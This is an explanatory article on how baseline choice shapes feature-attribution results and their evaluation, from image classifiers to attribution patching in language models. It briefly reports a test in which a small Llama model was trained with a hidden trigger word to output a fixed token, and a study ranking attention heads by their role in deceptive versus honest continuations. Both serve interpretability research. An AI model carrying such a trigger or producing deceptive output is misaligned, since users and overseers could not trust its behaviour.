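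The article also suggests that SmoothGrad maps look smooth because the method implicitly assumes that pixels are independent. That explanation relies on the similarity between the formulas, so it is weaker than it seemed. Smilkov and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that slopes fluctuate sharply even between images that look identical to a person, and averaging evens out the fluctuations. They presented this as a conjecture, with one plotted example of fluctuating slopes. They used noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range and found that averaging more than 50 noisy copies changed the maps little.

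### Does the best reference for photographs also suit tables?

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison of these references on tabular data in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*. Their five data sets covered physical activity, card fraud, crime in US communities, spam and criminal reoffending, and had between 11 and 561 columns. They combined six kinds of reference with four attribution methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two methods based on Shapley values. For each combination, they replaced the highest-attribution features with random noise and measured how far the model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell.

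No reference was consistently best. A constant, a blurred copy, Gaussian noise and samples from the training data often did well. Uniform noise and the most distant input often did little or no better than a random baseline, although uniform noise had done well on photographs. Haug and colleagues suggest that both can produce values far outside the data. For example, a table row of independent random values may describe a person who could not exist.

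Some of the similarities follow from the set-up. Haug and colleagues standardised the continuous columns, so a constant of zero would be the average row. On a nearly linear model, it should give almost the same attributions as using the training data as the reference. Blurring a table makes little sense because its columns have no natural neighbours. They averaged the blur over 1,000 random column orders, which pulls every value towards a common level. The results were almost identical to those of the constant.

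The success of Gaussian noise is harder to explain. Haug and colleagues point out that many natural quantities follow a bell curve, but they centred the noise on the row being explained rather than on the average of the data. Their ranking of references may not hold for deeper models, because they used networks with only one hidden layer. On the fraud data, every reference did equally well.

### A heartbeat at rest

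In some fields, specialists already compare data with a normal state. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, object to a zero baseline because no living heart produces an electrocardiogram of zeros. They use a recording of the person sitting as the reference for integrated gradients, since cardiologists compare a recording with one taken at rest.

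Two recordings rarely start at the same moment of a heartbeat. Without alignment, the method may subtract a peak in one from a flat stretch in the other, which is the problem of the shifted white bar in two photographs. Getnet and colleagues therefore slide the resting recording b along the target recording t and choose the shift s with the largest overlap:

s = the p that maximises |Σ t_k × b_(k+p)|

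They try only shifts within one heartbeat, because the signal then roughly repeats.

They tested this on 54 people doing seven activities, from sitting to running. A network identified the activity from three electrocardiogram leads with 98.5% accuracy. When they divided each heartbeat into four equal parts and added up the attributions, the parts around the P and T waves, the small waves before and after the heartbeat's tall spike, contributed most. The spike, called the QRS complex, contributed little. Getnet and colleagues find this plausible because exercise changes the shape of the P and T waves more than that of the QRS complex.

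The alignment may be part of the reason. Tall spikes dominate the overlap, so the chosen shift tends to line up the spikes. The difference between the recordings is then small at the spikes, which makes the attribution small even if the slope is steep. A single shift also can't line up several heartbeats if the person's heart beats faster than at rest. The main results show that a resting heartbeat gives a medically readable map, but not how much the new reference improved it, because they include no comparison with zeros or with an unshifted reference.

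### Letting the network define absence

Several recent methods search for a reference that is uninformative to the network itself. Choi and colleagues first take one training step in the wrong direction, so that the network partly "unlearns" the image. As the reference, they then use a slightly altered image that produces the same response in the original network as the unaltered image produces in the changed one.

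The network's confidence rises very steadily from this reference to the image, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99 on six networks, compared with 0.28 to 0.88 for ordinary integrated gradients. This is partly to be expected, because the search for the reference looks for a nearby change that lowers the confidence. The reported settings limit the total change to a length of 0.25, about 0.0006 per value if spread evenly over 150,528 values. A person can still see the whole object in such a reference, as in the altered microscope photograph that Sundararajan and colleagues warned against.

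Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, define a neutral input as one on the decision boundary, where a two-class network gives each class a probability of 0.5. As the baseline, they want the boundary point closest to the input being explained, provided that it lies within the data. To find candidates, their algorithm moves from a starting example towards random examples of whichever class currently has the lower probability, taking smaller steps as the probability nears 0.5.

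Morasso and colleagues value the nearest point on the decision boundary as a reference because its attributions should all be positive, which makes the signs easy to interpret. In a linear model, the shortest path to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its slope, so each attribution is proportional to the slope squared. For f = 4a + 2b + c, the attributions are always in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1, whatever the values of a, b and c. The attributions therefore can't show evidence against the class, and two very different inputs get the same percentages. Morasso and colleagues tested the algorithm only on synthetic data, including simulated brain images.

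When a model has many classes, an uninformative input could be one for which it gives every class the same probability. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) specifies this output and searches for an image that produces it. The method treats the square roots of the class probabilities as a point on a sphere and computes the shortest arc to the point where all probabilities are equal. It then changes the image in small steps to follow that arc, penalizing speckled changes, and adds up the slope times the change at each step.

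By one of the measures used, the sizes of the resulting attributions matched changes in confidence better than those of ten other methods on five of six image networks. But the search can stop before the probabilities are equal, and the attributions explain the difference from whatever image it has reached. That image depends on the step limits and smoothing, which people still have to set. An image that produces equal probabilities can also contain information about the classes. For example, a photograph of a gazelle and a goat could leave a two-class network undecided because it contains strong evidence for both.

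Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, give unequal weights to six simple references: black, white, the image's median colour, the average colour of its corners and two noise images. For each reference, they compute integrated gradients and count how many of the top-ranked pixels they have to mask to halve the score. The fewer pixels they have to mask, the larger the reference's weight. The weighted attributions sum to the image's score minus the weighted average score of the references.

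On seven networks, the weighted maps did better than equally weighted ones in a masking test, by 27% on average. This comparison is partly circular, since a masking test also sets the weights. Overlap with the objects' outlines, which aren't used to set the weights, improved by 12%. The method took 3.45 seconds per image instead of 0.60. It also has to replace the masked pixels with something, so the user must choose a neutral value before using the method to judge which references are neutral.

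## How references and attributions are tested

The correct attributions for a trained network aren't known, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. The most common tests change the features that a method ranks highest and measure how much the network's score changes. These tests also require choosing a reference, because the changed features need new values.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

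The deletion test takes one image and its attribution map and works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top pixel, or a small batch of top pixels, with a fixed value such as black, and run the network again.
3. Continue down the ranking until no original pixel is left, recording the score after each step.
4. Add up the recorded scores, which gives the area under the curve.

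A low total is good because it means the score fell early. The insertion test instead starts from an image made only of replacement values and restores the original pixels, highest attribution first, so a high total is good.

The three-feature model f = 4a + 2b + c shows where the reference comes in. At the input (0.6, 1, 1) the score is 5.4. Gradient times difference gives 2.4, 2 and 1 with a black reference of 0, so it ranks the features a, b, c. With a mid-grey reference of 0.5 it gives 0.4, 1 and 0.5, and the ranking is b, c, a. Both rankings can take both tests, with either black or grey as the replacement:

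| Ranking | Deletion with black (lower is better) | Deletion with grey (lower is better) | Insertion into black (higher is better) | Insertion into grey (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (black reference) | 4.0 | 12.5 | 12.2 | 14.2 |
| b, c, a (grey reference) | 5.8 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 14.9 |

Each ranking does best when the test uses its own reference. This always happens in a linear model, because replacing x_i with r_i lowers the score by w_i(x_i − r_i), where w_i is the slope. Ranking features by gradient times difference, with r as the reference, therefore gives the best order. A researcher who deletes pixels by setting them to black thus learns very little from finding that a black reference works best.

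### Eleven ways to delete a pixel

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much this matters for real networks. They computed more than 20,000 attribution maps for two ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet50V2 and a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They then ran the deletion and insertion tests with up to eleven kinds of replacement:

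- a single colour: zero, a random colour, the average or median colour of the data set, or the image's own average colour
- uniform or normally distributed noise
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole picture or only locally
- a version of the image with its spatial frequencies scrambled, in either strength or position

The deletion test ranked the attribution methods very differently depending on the replacement, on both networks, so someone could often make a preferred method win by choosing the right replacement. The insertion rankings were much steadier on ResNet50V2, though somewhat less so on the Vision Transformer.

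That steadiness may not be a good sign. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each partly replaced image was by how far the network's internal representation of it was from that of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images still close to it. They think methods score well on insertion mainly by quickly restoring something the network can recognise, whatever the replacement was. This explanation fits the curves, but they did not test it separately.

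They also proved that the problem exists even in linear models. With zero as the replacement, the best methods are gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages the scores of randomly masked copies. With uniform noise, they conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best. The second proof has a sign error. It adds noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted pixel, which raises the pixel by 0.5 on average, so deleting the pixels with the largest slopes first would raise the score and give the worst possible total. Subtracting the noise would make the result correct. Either way, the best order depends only on the slopes and not on the pixel values, so they are still right that changing the replacement changes which method is best.

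Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to make rankings less dependent on the replacement. Picard and colleagues tried this with 10 replacements and 12 attribution methods on ResNet50V2, and the rankings still changed with the replacement. They suspect that Blücher and colleagues found more stable rankings because their replacements removed little information.

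### Can a network see an empty image?

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove a pixel's information without making the image unlike the network's training data. None of the eleven replacements they tested met both criteria, and those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data. ResNet50V2 still confidently predicted a class for most images made entirely of replacement values.

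Filling the gap with generated background keeps the picture realistic but can restore the deleted evidence. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. Deletion should then remove the snow first, but an image generator given a snowy scene will fill the gap with more snow. In another example, one attribution method picked pixels at random and another in a structured way. The generator reconstructed much the same picture from both, so the two methods got identical deletion scores.

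Their own remedy is to compute a blank image for each network. If h(x) is the list of numbers entering the network's last layer, they search for the image that minimises

‖h(x)‖²

To keep the baseline from looking like noise, they fix the amplitude of each spatial frequency at its average in the data and let the search change only the phase. The nine networks they tried produced very different baselines. On ResNet50V2, the new baseline balanced removing information against staying close to the training data better than the other eleven did.

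This moves the zero reference from the input to an inner layer. Unlike the inner zeros that Cui and Fan objected to, this one comes with an image that people can look at. But when h(x) is zero, the logits equal the last layer's biases, which may differ between classes. The search may also stop before it finds the best image. A better compromise is not evidence that the new deletion test ranks attribution methods correctly, since there is still no independent ranking to compare its ranking with.

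### A blurred reference in a blurring test

The ablations in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* show the same circularity when comparing references instead of methods. The article computes attributions for 1,000 correctly classified photographs with integrated gradients or expected gradients, using each of its references in turn. It then removes the top-ranked pixels by setting them to the mean or blurring them, and plots how much of the logit remains.

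References from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred reference did equally well, but only when the test also deleted pixels by blurring. Both blurs had the same width, so the deleted pixels took exactly the values they had in the reference. A similar match between the reference and the deleted pixels may have helped the training-data and noise references in the other test. In a linear model, averaging over training images is equivalent to using the mean image as the reference, and the average of uniform noise is mid-grey, which is probably fairly close to the mean colour of photographs.

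The article leaves for future work whether the noise reference would do even better if the test replaced pixels with noise. But using the same reference as the test does not guarantee success. When Haug and colleagues replaced table columns with random noise, the uniform noise reference still did badly.

A second test in the article replaced a box around the centre of the attribution map, because a single deleted pixel can largely be inferred from its neighbours. All the references did about equally well, and only slightly better than maps of random noise. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle of the image, and the centre of a random map is also near the middle, so its box covers the object too.

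Retraining avoids part of the problem because the new network sees the replacement value during training. Hooker and colleagues delete the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network on the result and measure how much accuracy drops. But this test measures what a new network can learn, not what the old one used. If two features carry the same information and the old network used only the first, deleting it barely lowers the new network's accuracy, because the new network can use the second. A correct attribution would then score poorly. The test also needs a complete training run for every method and every amount of deletion.

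### Tests with a known answer

Another approach is to build a model whose workings are known, so that the correct attributions can be calculated. *XAI-Units* does this with small hand-built networks, each of which has one kind of behaviour. For most of them, the correct attribution of a feature is the drop in the output when that feature is set to zero:

correct a_i = M(x) − M(x with x_i = 0)

where M is the network. This is occlusion with a zero reference, so a method with another reference loses points even if it answers its own question perfectly. For the three-feature model at (0.5, 1, 1), the correct answer by this formula is 2, 2 and 1. With mid-grey as the reference, the exact contributions are 0, 1 and 0.5. The benchmark would record a mean squared error of (4 + 1 + 0.25)/3 = 1.75, all of it from the choice of reference.

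These are the mean squared errors of three methods on the hand-built networks. The Shapley column averages over randomly sampled orders of switching the features on:

| Behaviour of the network | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 |
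| A zero has a meaning of its own | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logical AND | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

The second and third rows also depend on which feature the benchmark removes first, because the order affects the attributions when features interact. Suppose x has a weight of 1 when a switch c is 0 and a weight of 3 when c is 1. If x and c are both 1, the output is 3. The benchmark removes x first, so it assigns 3 to x and 0 to c. Shapley values average over both orders and assign 2 to x and 1 to c. Both attributions add up to 3, but the benchmark counts the Shapley values as an error.

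In the cancelling network, the benchmark removes the switch first. If x would contribute 2 and the switch cancels it, the correct attributions are 2 for x and −2 for the switch. Gradient times input gives 0 for both, because the network's gradient is zero at that input. Those zeros would be correct if the benchmark removed x first.

The test in the fourth row contradicts its own motivating example, a heart rate of zero, which a model should treat as a sign of cardiac arrest. The benchmark's developers write that a good method should give this value a nonzero attribution, but their formula compares the input with a copy in which the feature is set to zero. If the feature is already zero, the two are identical and the correct attribution under the formula is 0. Integrated gradients therefore has a perfect score on this test even though it gives the heart rate of zero no attribution. Gradient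 times input also gives 0 to features that are zero, so its large error must come from the other features.

The benchmark uses a zero reference except for the logical networks, whose inputs are −1 for false and 1 for true, so zero is not a valid value. For these networks, it compares the input with a reference in which every feature is false if the output is true, and true if the output is false. Gradient times input can't make that comparison because its implicit reference is always zero. It isn't clear how much of its error comes from the reference, because it also relies on the gradient at a single point in a network with flat regions.

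The benchmark is most useful for finding plain mistakes. One network has features that add the same amount to every class, so they should receive zero attribution when the class probability is explained. DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9, which the developers traced to Captum, a widely used software library. Captum applied DeepLIFT's normalisation, which subtracts the average contribution over all classes, to the probabilities instead of the logits. The error was 0.991 when using the logits without normalisation, and zero when using the logits with normalisation.

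A good reference is also not enough. In one test, the developers trained a small Llama language model to answer with a fixed token whenever the word "Bumfuzzle" appeared in the prompt. They gave every attribution method white space as the reference, which they considered more neutral than a zero vector. The score rose with the share of attribution on the trigger word. Replacing words with white space scored 1.000, Shapley values 0.669 and integrated gradients 0.040. The developers suspect that integrated gradients scored low because it follows a straight path between word vectors, and the points between two tokens don't correspond to any text.

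### What the Lorenz equations can check

The equations of the Lorenz-63 system are exact, so they provide a known answer that nobody had to design. Higgs and colleagues calculated the slopes of these equations and used them in place of the network's slopes in the attribution formulas. This gave one physical benchmark for gradient times input and another for integrated gradients.

Each family of methods did well against its own benchmark, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.99 in the sizes of the attributions. (These figures exclude one LRP variant that ignores negative contributions.) The correlations fell to between 0.19 and 0.33 against the other family's benchmark. The signs agreed in 90% to 100% of cases with a family's own benchmark and still in 65% to 76% with the other family's, so a test that checks only signs can miss most of the difference. The two families differ in how they take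 the slopes as well as in how they set the reference, so these figures do not measure the effect of the reference alone.

To show that effect, Higgs and colleagues ran integrated gradients twice on the same network. The states of the Lorenz system form two lobes. With the average state as the reference, the importance of the inputs was roughly the same on both lobes. With an extreme state at the far left as the reference, it was close to zero on the nearby part of the left lobe and grew towards the right. They show this in maps and do not quantify it. They also tried Shapley values with real states close to the input as references, and those maps resembled plain gradients, as expected when the reference is almost identical to the input.

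The physical benchmark tests the network and the attribution method together. A mismatch can mean that the method is wrong, or that the network has learned the wrong physics and the attributions correctly reflect this. The second could explain why the attributions matched the equations least well in the calm parts of the lobes, even though the network's forecasts were best there. Errors grow slowly in those parts, so a network can forecast well with the wrong slopes.

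### A plausible map of the wrong evidence

People often judge a reference by whether the map highlights the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows why this is weak evidence, with altered handwritten digits. In every image, the top left corner has the brightness

255 × y / 9

where y is the digit, so a 0 has a black corner and a 9 a white one. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate. Its accuracy depended heavily on the corner, as removing the patch from the test images confirmed.

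The article compares two maps for this network. The first, from an edge detector with some smoothing, doesn't use the network and traces the digit neatly. The second, from expected gradients with the training data as the reference, highlights the corner. Most people would prefer the first map because they assume that the network recognizes digits the way they do.

In images of the digit 0, the corner is black. If black is encoded as 0, gradient times input gives the corner an attribution of exactly zero, so a user who checked only those images would find no sign of the shortcut.

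Measures that compare an attribution map with the object's outline have the same weakness. On the image sets of *XAI-Units*, gradient times input placed 95.5% of its attribution on the shape for a convolutional network trained with balanced backgrounds, and 49.7% for one trained on images where certain shapes usually appeared with certain backgrounds. The lower figure is no reason to reject the method, because the second network had learned to use the background.

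Even the weight-randomisation test can mislead. In the article's second altered data set, noise is scattered across each digit, and its brightness encodes the class. The trained network is more than 99% accurate and its maps correctly highlight the noise, but they look just like the maps of a network with random weights.

### What complete attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. If the models can be flexible enough, as neural networks can, these attributions can be no better than guessing for some questions about what the model does near the input.

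Two models with one feature are enough to see why. Take the reference 0 and the input 1, and let

f = x and g = 3x − 2x²

Both f and g rise from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, so every complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1. Suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to say whether a slightly larger x would raise the score. If they answer "yes" with probability p, they are right with probability p for f and 1 − p for g, so their average accuracy across the two functions is ½ for any p.

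Linearity extends the argument to scores that are sums of terms with one feature each, because a linear method can explain each term separately. If the method also gives zero attribution to features that a term does not use, completeness fixes the attribution of every feature. A term's slope near the input can then change without affecting any attribution, as long as the term keeps the same values at the input and the baseline.

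The argument depends on its assumption about the models. In a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input is both complete and linear, and dividing each attribution by x_i recovers the exact slope wherever x_i isn't zero. The argument doesn't apply to such a network because its output changes linearly along the straight line from zero to the input.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often attributions mislead people about the networks they actually train. Nor does it make the attributions wrong, since f and g both rise by 1 from the reference. Gradient times input gives 1 for f and −1 for g. It gets the direction right in both cases because it is not complete for g, where the change was +1.

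Sarpong and Commey treat the result as a trade-off in which choosing a method means choosing which properties to keep. They also take it to show that methods must disagree. Methods do disagree in practice, and Krishna and colleagues found a median rank correlation below 0.5 when they compared six of them on four tasks. But that is a separate problem, because in the example with f and g, all complete methods agree perfectly and still cannot reveal the slope.

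In practice, one more forward pass settles the question, which no complete attribution could do. At x = 1.01, f is 1.01 and g is about 0.99.

### Checks that work with any reference

The completeness error is the gap between the sum of the attributions and f(x) − f(x′). It can be computed without deciding which reference is right. Sarpong and Commey give the example 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The output has risen by 0.993 from its value at zero, but gradient times input gives 0.034, an error of about 97%. A small error doesn't prove that the shares are right, as we saw in the cancelling switch example, with its 0 and 0.

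A broader version of this check is called infidelity. It applies many changes I to the input and measures how well the attributions predict the result:

infidelity = E[(Σ I_i × a_i − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The formula multiplies a_i by the size of the change, so a_i has to be a slope. Contributions such as gradient times input therefore have to be divided by x_i − x′_i first. The user also has to choose the changes. Small random changes test the slopes, while setting features to zero makes zero the reference again.

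Max-sensitivity measures stability as the largest change in the attributions when the input moves by no more than a set distance. *XAI-Units* measured it on trained networks that had learned a function with a sharp corner, and found averages of 96.6 for gradient times input, 17.9 for integrated gradients and 1.0 for Shapley values. Low values are desirable only alongside other evidence, because a method that produced the same attributions for every input would get the best possible score, zero.

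Users can also state several reasonable references, compute attributions against each and see which conclusions hold for all. In the example at the start of this section, b contributes more than c with both the black and the grey reference, but a contributes most only with the black one. Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the reference a failure only if researchers don't say which one they used, or present the result as the only correct attribution. They are less careful when they call a zero reference "almost always wrong" for images and cite *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, which reaches no conclusion about the best reference.

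Their reporting checklist has ten items. The right-hand column shows what each would involve for a gradient-times-input map:

| What to report | For gradient times input |
|---|---|
| Model and score | Whether the map explains a logit or a probability |
| Features and display | How the colours were combined, and whether signs were kept |
| Reference | Zeros, and what they stand for after preprocessing |
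| Meaning of absence | A feature set to zero |
| Path or sampling | None; one gradient, taken at the input |
| Guaranteed properties | Complete only for some networks, such as ReLU networks without biases |
| Approximation and randomness | No sampling; the completeness error |
| Sanity checks | Results with random weights or shuffled labels |
| Accuracy and stability | At least one measure of each |
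| Known failures that may apply | Saturation, and features whose value is zero |

Sarpong and Commey fill in the checklist for integrated gradients on an image classifier. They list the blurred reference, its width, the 200 steps and an integration error below 1%. For accuracy, they report an insertion score of 0.74 but not which image the test inserted the pixels into. They note elsewhere that the insertion curve depends on that image, so the checklist needs a second entry for the reference used in the test.

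## The same product on activations inside language models

A hidden unit's activation is its output for a particular input. Backpropagation computes the slope of the network's score with respect to each activation as well as each input, so multiplying an activation by its slope can estimate what that unit contributed to the score. Researchers use this product to find the parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour.

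Activation patching is the exact but slow method. It runs the model on a prompt, replaces one activation with another value, lets the later layers recompute and records the change in the score. Nanda illustrates it with a pair of prompts in the 2023 post *Attribution Patching*. GPT-2 Small tends to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the expected answer is "John". Copying activations from one run into the other, one at a time, shows which ones carry the information about who gave the bag.

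Every replacement needs its own forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Nanda's cheap estimate, attribution patching, is

change in score ≈ (replacement − original activation) × gradient

with the gradient taken at the original activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all activations at once. For every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda puts the speed-up at about 30,000 times. When a component outputs a list of numbers, the user adds up its products, as for a word vector.

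This is gradient times difference with the sign reversed, because it estimates the change that the replacement causes. If the replacement is zero, it equals minus gradient times activation. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that the version for connections between components is "essentially identical" to gradient times input with a baseline.

### One prompt, four references

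Suppose the logit of "Mary" depends on three hidden units at the last word:

f = 1.5a − 1.5b + 2c

Unit a is active when John has appeared twice, b when Mary has appeared twice, and c when a name should come next. On the original prompt their activations are (2, 0, 3) and the score is 9. On the second prompt they are (0, 2, 3) and the score is 3. Let their averages over ordinary text be (0.2, 0.2, 0.5). The contributions, with the usual sign, are:

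| Reference | Activations (a, b, c) | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Average over ordinary text | (0.2, 0.2, 0.5) | 2.7 | 0.3 | 5 | 8 |
| Average over the two prompts | (1, 1, 3) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Second prompt | (0, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

With a zero baseline, unit c gets most of the credit and b gets none, because b is inactive. If the second prompt is the baseline instead, c gets none, because its activation is 3 in both runs. Unit b gets as much credit as a, because it is inactive on the original prompt but active on the second.

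The two averages also differ on c. Averaging over similar prompts keeps whatever they have in common, so c stays at 3 and drops out. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses an average of this kind in its tests and describes it as leaving the model with information about the task but not about the specific input.

Nanda wants units like c to disappear. Any prompt sets off many computations at once, such as recognising English, predicting that a name comes next and copying names that have already appeared. Two prompts that differ in one name set off most of these equally, so only the part that tracks the name remains. Explaining the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" removes even more, since units that raise both cancel. The pair therefore can't show how the model predicts that a name should come next. That would take a second prompt that doesn't call for a name.

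Some omissions are less obvious. GPT-2 computes the activations at each word from that word and the ones before it, so all activations at the first eight words are identical in the two runs and get an attribution of zero. This includes the activations at the first mention of Mary, even though the model copies its answer from there.

### Choosing the second prompt

The user also has to decide which run to alter. Copying activations from the original prompt's run into the second prompt's run shows which of them are sufficient to bring back "Mary", and copying in the other direction shows which are necessary. If either of two units is enough for the answer, inserting one restores it, but removing one changes nothing. If both are required, removing either one destroys the answer, and inserting only one does not restore it.

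A partial recovery can also be misleading. Nanda notes that if the logit difference is 3 on one prompt and −3 on the other, setting all the logits to zero recovers half the gap between them.

In longer texts, tokens at the same position may not correspond. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses the formula to rank attention heads by how much they matter for a model's choice between a deceptive and an honest continuation. If the honest sentence is shorter, the researchers add more honest sentences until there are enough tokens, then pair the tokens of the two texts by position. The third token may be a verb in one text and a noun in the other, so the differences can reflect wording as well as honesty.

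*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) shows how a badly matched prompt can distort a result. The researchers tested whether a small set of attention heads was enough for a labelling task by replacing the other heads' activations with those from the next prompt in the file. When the labels were ordinary words, the next prompt contained the same sentences with the labels exchanged, so the replacement injected the opposite rule. When the labels were invented symbols, the next prompt contained the same sentences with different symbols but the same rule, so the replacement could only help. After the researchers matched the prompts properly, the Qwen model's value on the symbol task fell from +0.49 to −0.28, and another result reversed.

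The choice of baseline may matter less when all the candidates remove the same information. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of altering a protein sequence, including masking and shuffling, to study how the protein model ESM-3 detects repeats. The type of alteration had more effect on how many components the researchers needed than on the mechanism they found.

### Is zero more natural inside a model?

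There is usually no reason to think that zero is a neutral baseline for an attention head's output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for component activations. The next layer's bias can cancel a constant added to a unit's output, so the product can change while the model's output stays the same, as Kindermans and colleagues showed with shifted digit images.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average μ and its deviation from that average. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, and setting it to the average removes only the deviation. The estimates split in the same way, where g is the gradient:

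a × g = μ × g + (a − μ) × g

For unit c and ordinary text, this is 6 = 1 + 5, where the 1 is the effect of a constant that the unit supplies on average whatever the prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* still uses a zero baseline, because in preliminary experiments the averages often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads in some way.

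Zero is an especially odd baseline for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a language model adds its output. Layer normalisation rescales this vector before later layers read it, and a vector of zeros has no direction to rescale. The products for the vector just before the last rescaling sum to almost zero, as they do for any input to a normalisation layer, even though setting that vector to zero would erase everything the model has computed.

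Zero makes most sense for sparse features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as

x = Σ f_i v_i + b + ε

where each feature i has a fixed direction v_i and a strength f_i, b is a constant and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero on any given word. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features per word for a layer of 500 neurons. A strength of zero means "inactive", which is the usual state of most features.

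Even so, setting every feature to zero leaves b + ε, so it is a different reference from setting x to zero. A feature that was active throughout English text would also be an exception, since it would usually be on in an English prompt.

Marks and colleagues take the baseline from a second prompt when they have one. To study grammar in the small model Pythia-70M, they compare "The teacher" with "The teachers" and explain the model's preference for "are" over "is". Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

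When they have only one input, they use zero as the reference. They did this for a classifier that predicted people's professions, trained on data in which gender and profession always coincided. They ranked its features by attribution relative to zero, and a person removed those that seemed irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the output matched the person's gender 54.0% of the time, close to chance, down from 87.4%. This is good evidence that the zero reference found features worth inspecting, but not that the size of each attribution was right.

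### Do conclusions survive a change of reference?

Different baselines sometimes give the same result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts whose addition examples give answers that are one too high, so that the model learns to do the same. The researchers replaced the outputs of the attention heads responsible for the extra one with zero, with their average over 100 ordinary sums, or with their outputs on a matching ordinary sum. In all three cases, the model stopped adding the extra one, and its accuracy at ordinary addition rose to 100%.

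*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) got a less stable result when it tested whether circuits work better on the group of inputs they came from than on other groups. A circuit is a small part of a network that is supposed to carry out a task by itself, and researchers test it by replacing the activations outside it. When the replacements came from other prompts, circuits did slightly better on their own group in every model (p ≤ 0.028). With averages, the advantage was not significant in any model (p between 0.09 and 0.21). With zeros, it vanished, but accuracy in the larger models also collapsed almost completely, so that test could hardly have detected any difference. Averages left an accuracy of 0.14 to 0.68. The researchers conclude that the small advantage depends on the replacement activations and does not show that the circuits are specialised.

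Hanna and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that zeros may lie outside a model's normal range, so such collapses can happen even when the replaced components are unimportant. Zeroing can also leave accuracy high when the replaced components are important. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, a 2026 work on low-resource languages, some heads outside the proposed circuit preserved accuracy well when all the other heads were set to zero, but setting those heads to zero did much less damage than removing the circuit. The researchers suggest that zeroing the other heads may have removed some that were interfering with the answer.

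A benchmark for circuits needs its own reference, as the deletion test for images does. *MIB* (2025) compares circuits found using three kinds of reference: activations from a second prompt, average activations, and "optimal" constants chosen to minimise the model's loss after the replacement. It then tests all the circuits with second prompts, which favours circuits found the same way.

### How close is the estimate to a real replacement?

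Nanda found that the estimate was good for the outputs of individual heads in GPT-2 Small but poor for the residual stream and for the first MLP layer, which processes each word's vector separately. In the same year, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reported that the estimates for connections explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects.

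Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which the estimate misses important components. First, the softmax that produces attention weights can saturate, which leaves almost no gradient. They therefore recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what follows it. Second, a component's direct and indirect effects can cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the component looks unimportant. To fix this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In this example, the estimate is 10 when the layer carrying the indirect effect is blocked.

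On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components in fewer forward passes than the alternatives they tried, and their corrections usually helped further. The method was only somewhat less effective when the second prompt was unrelated text. They advise using it as a filter, then checking the top candidates with real replacements.

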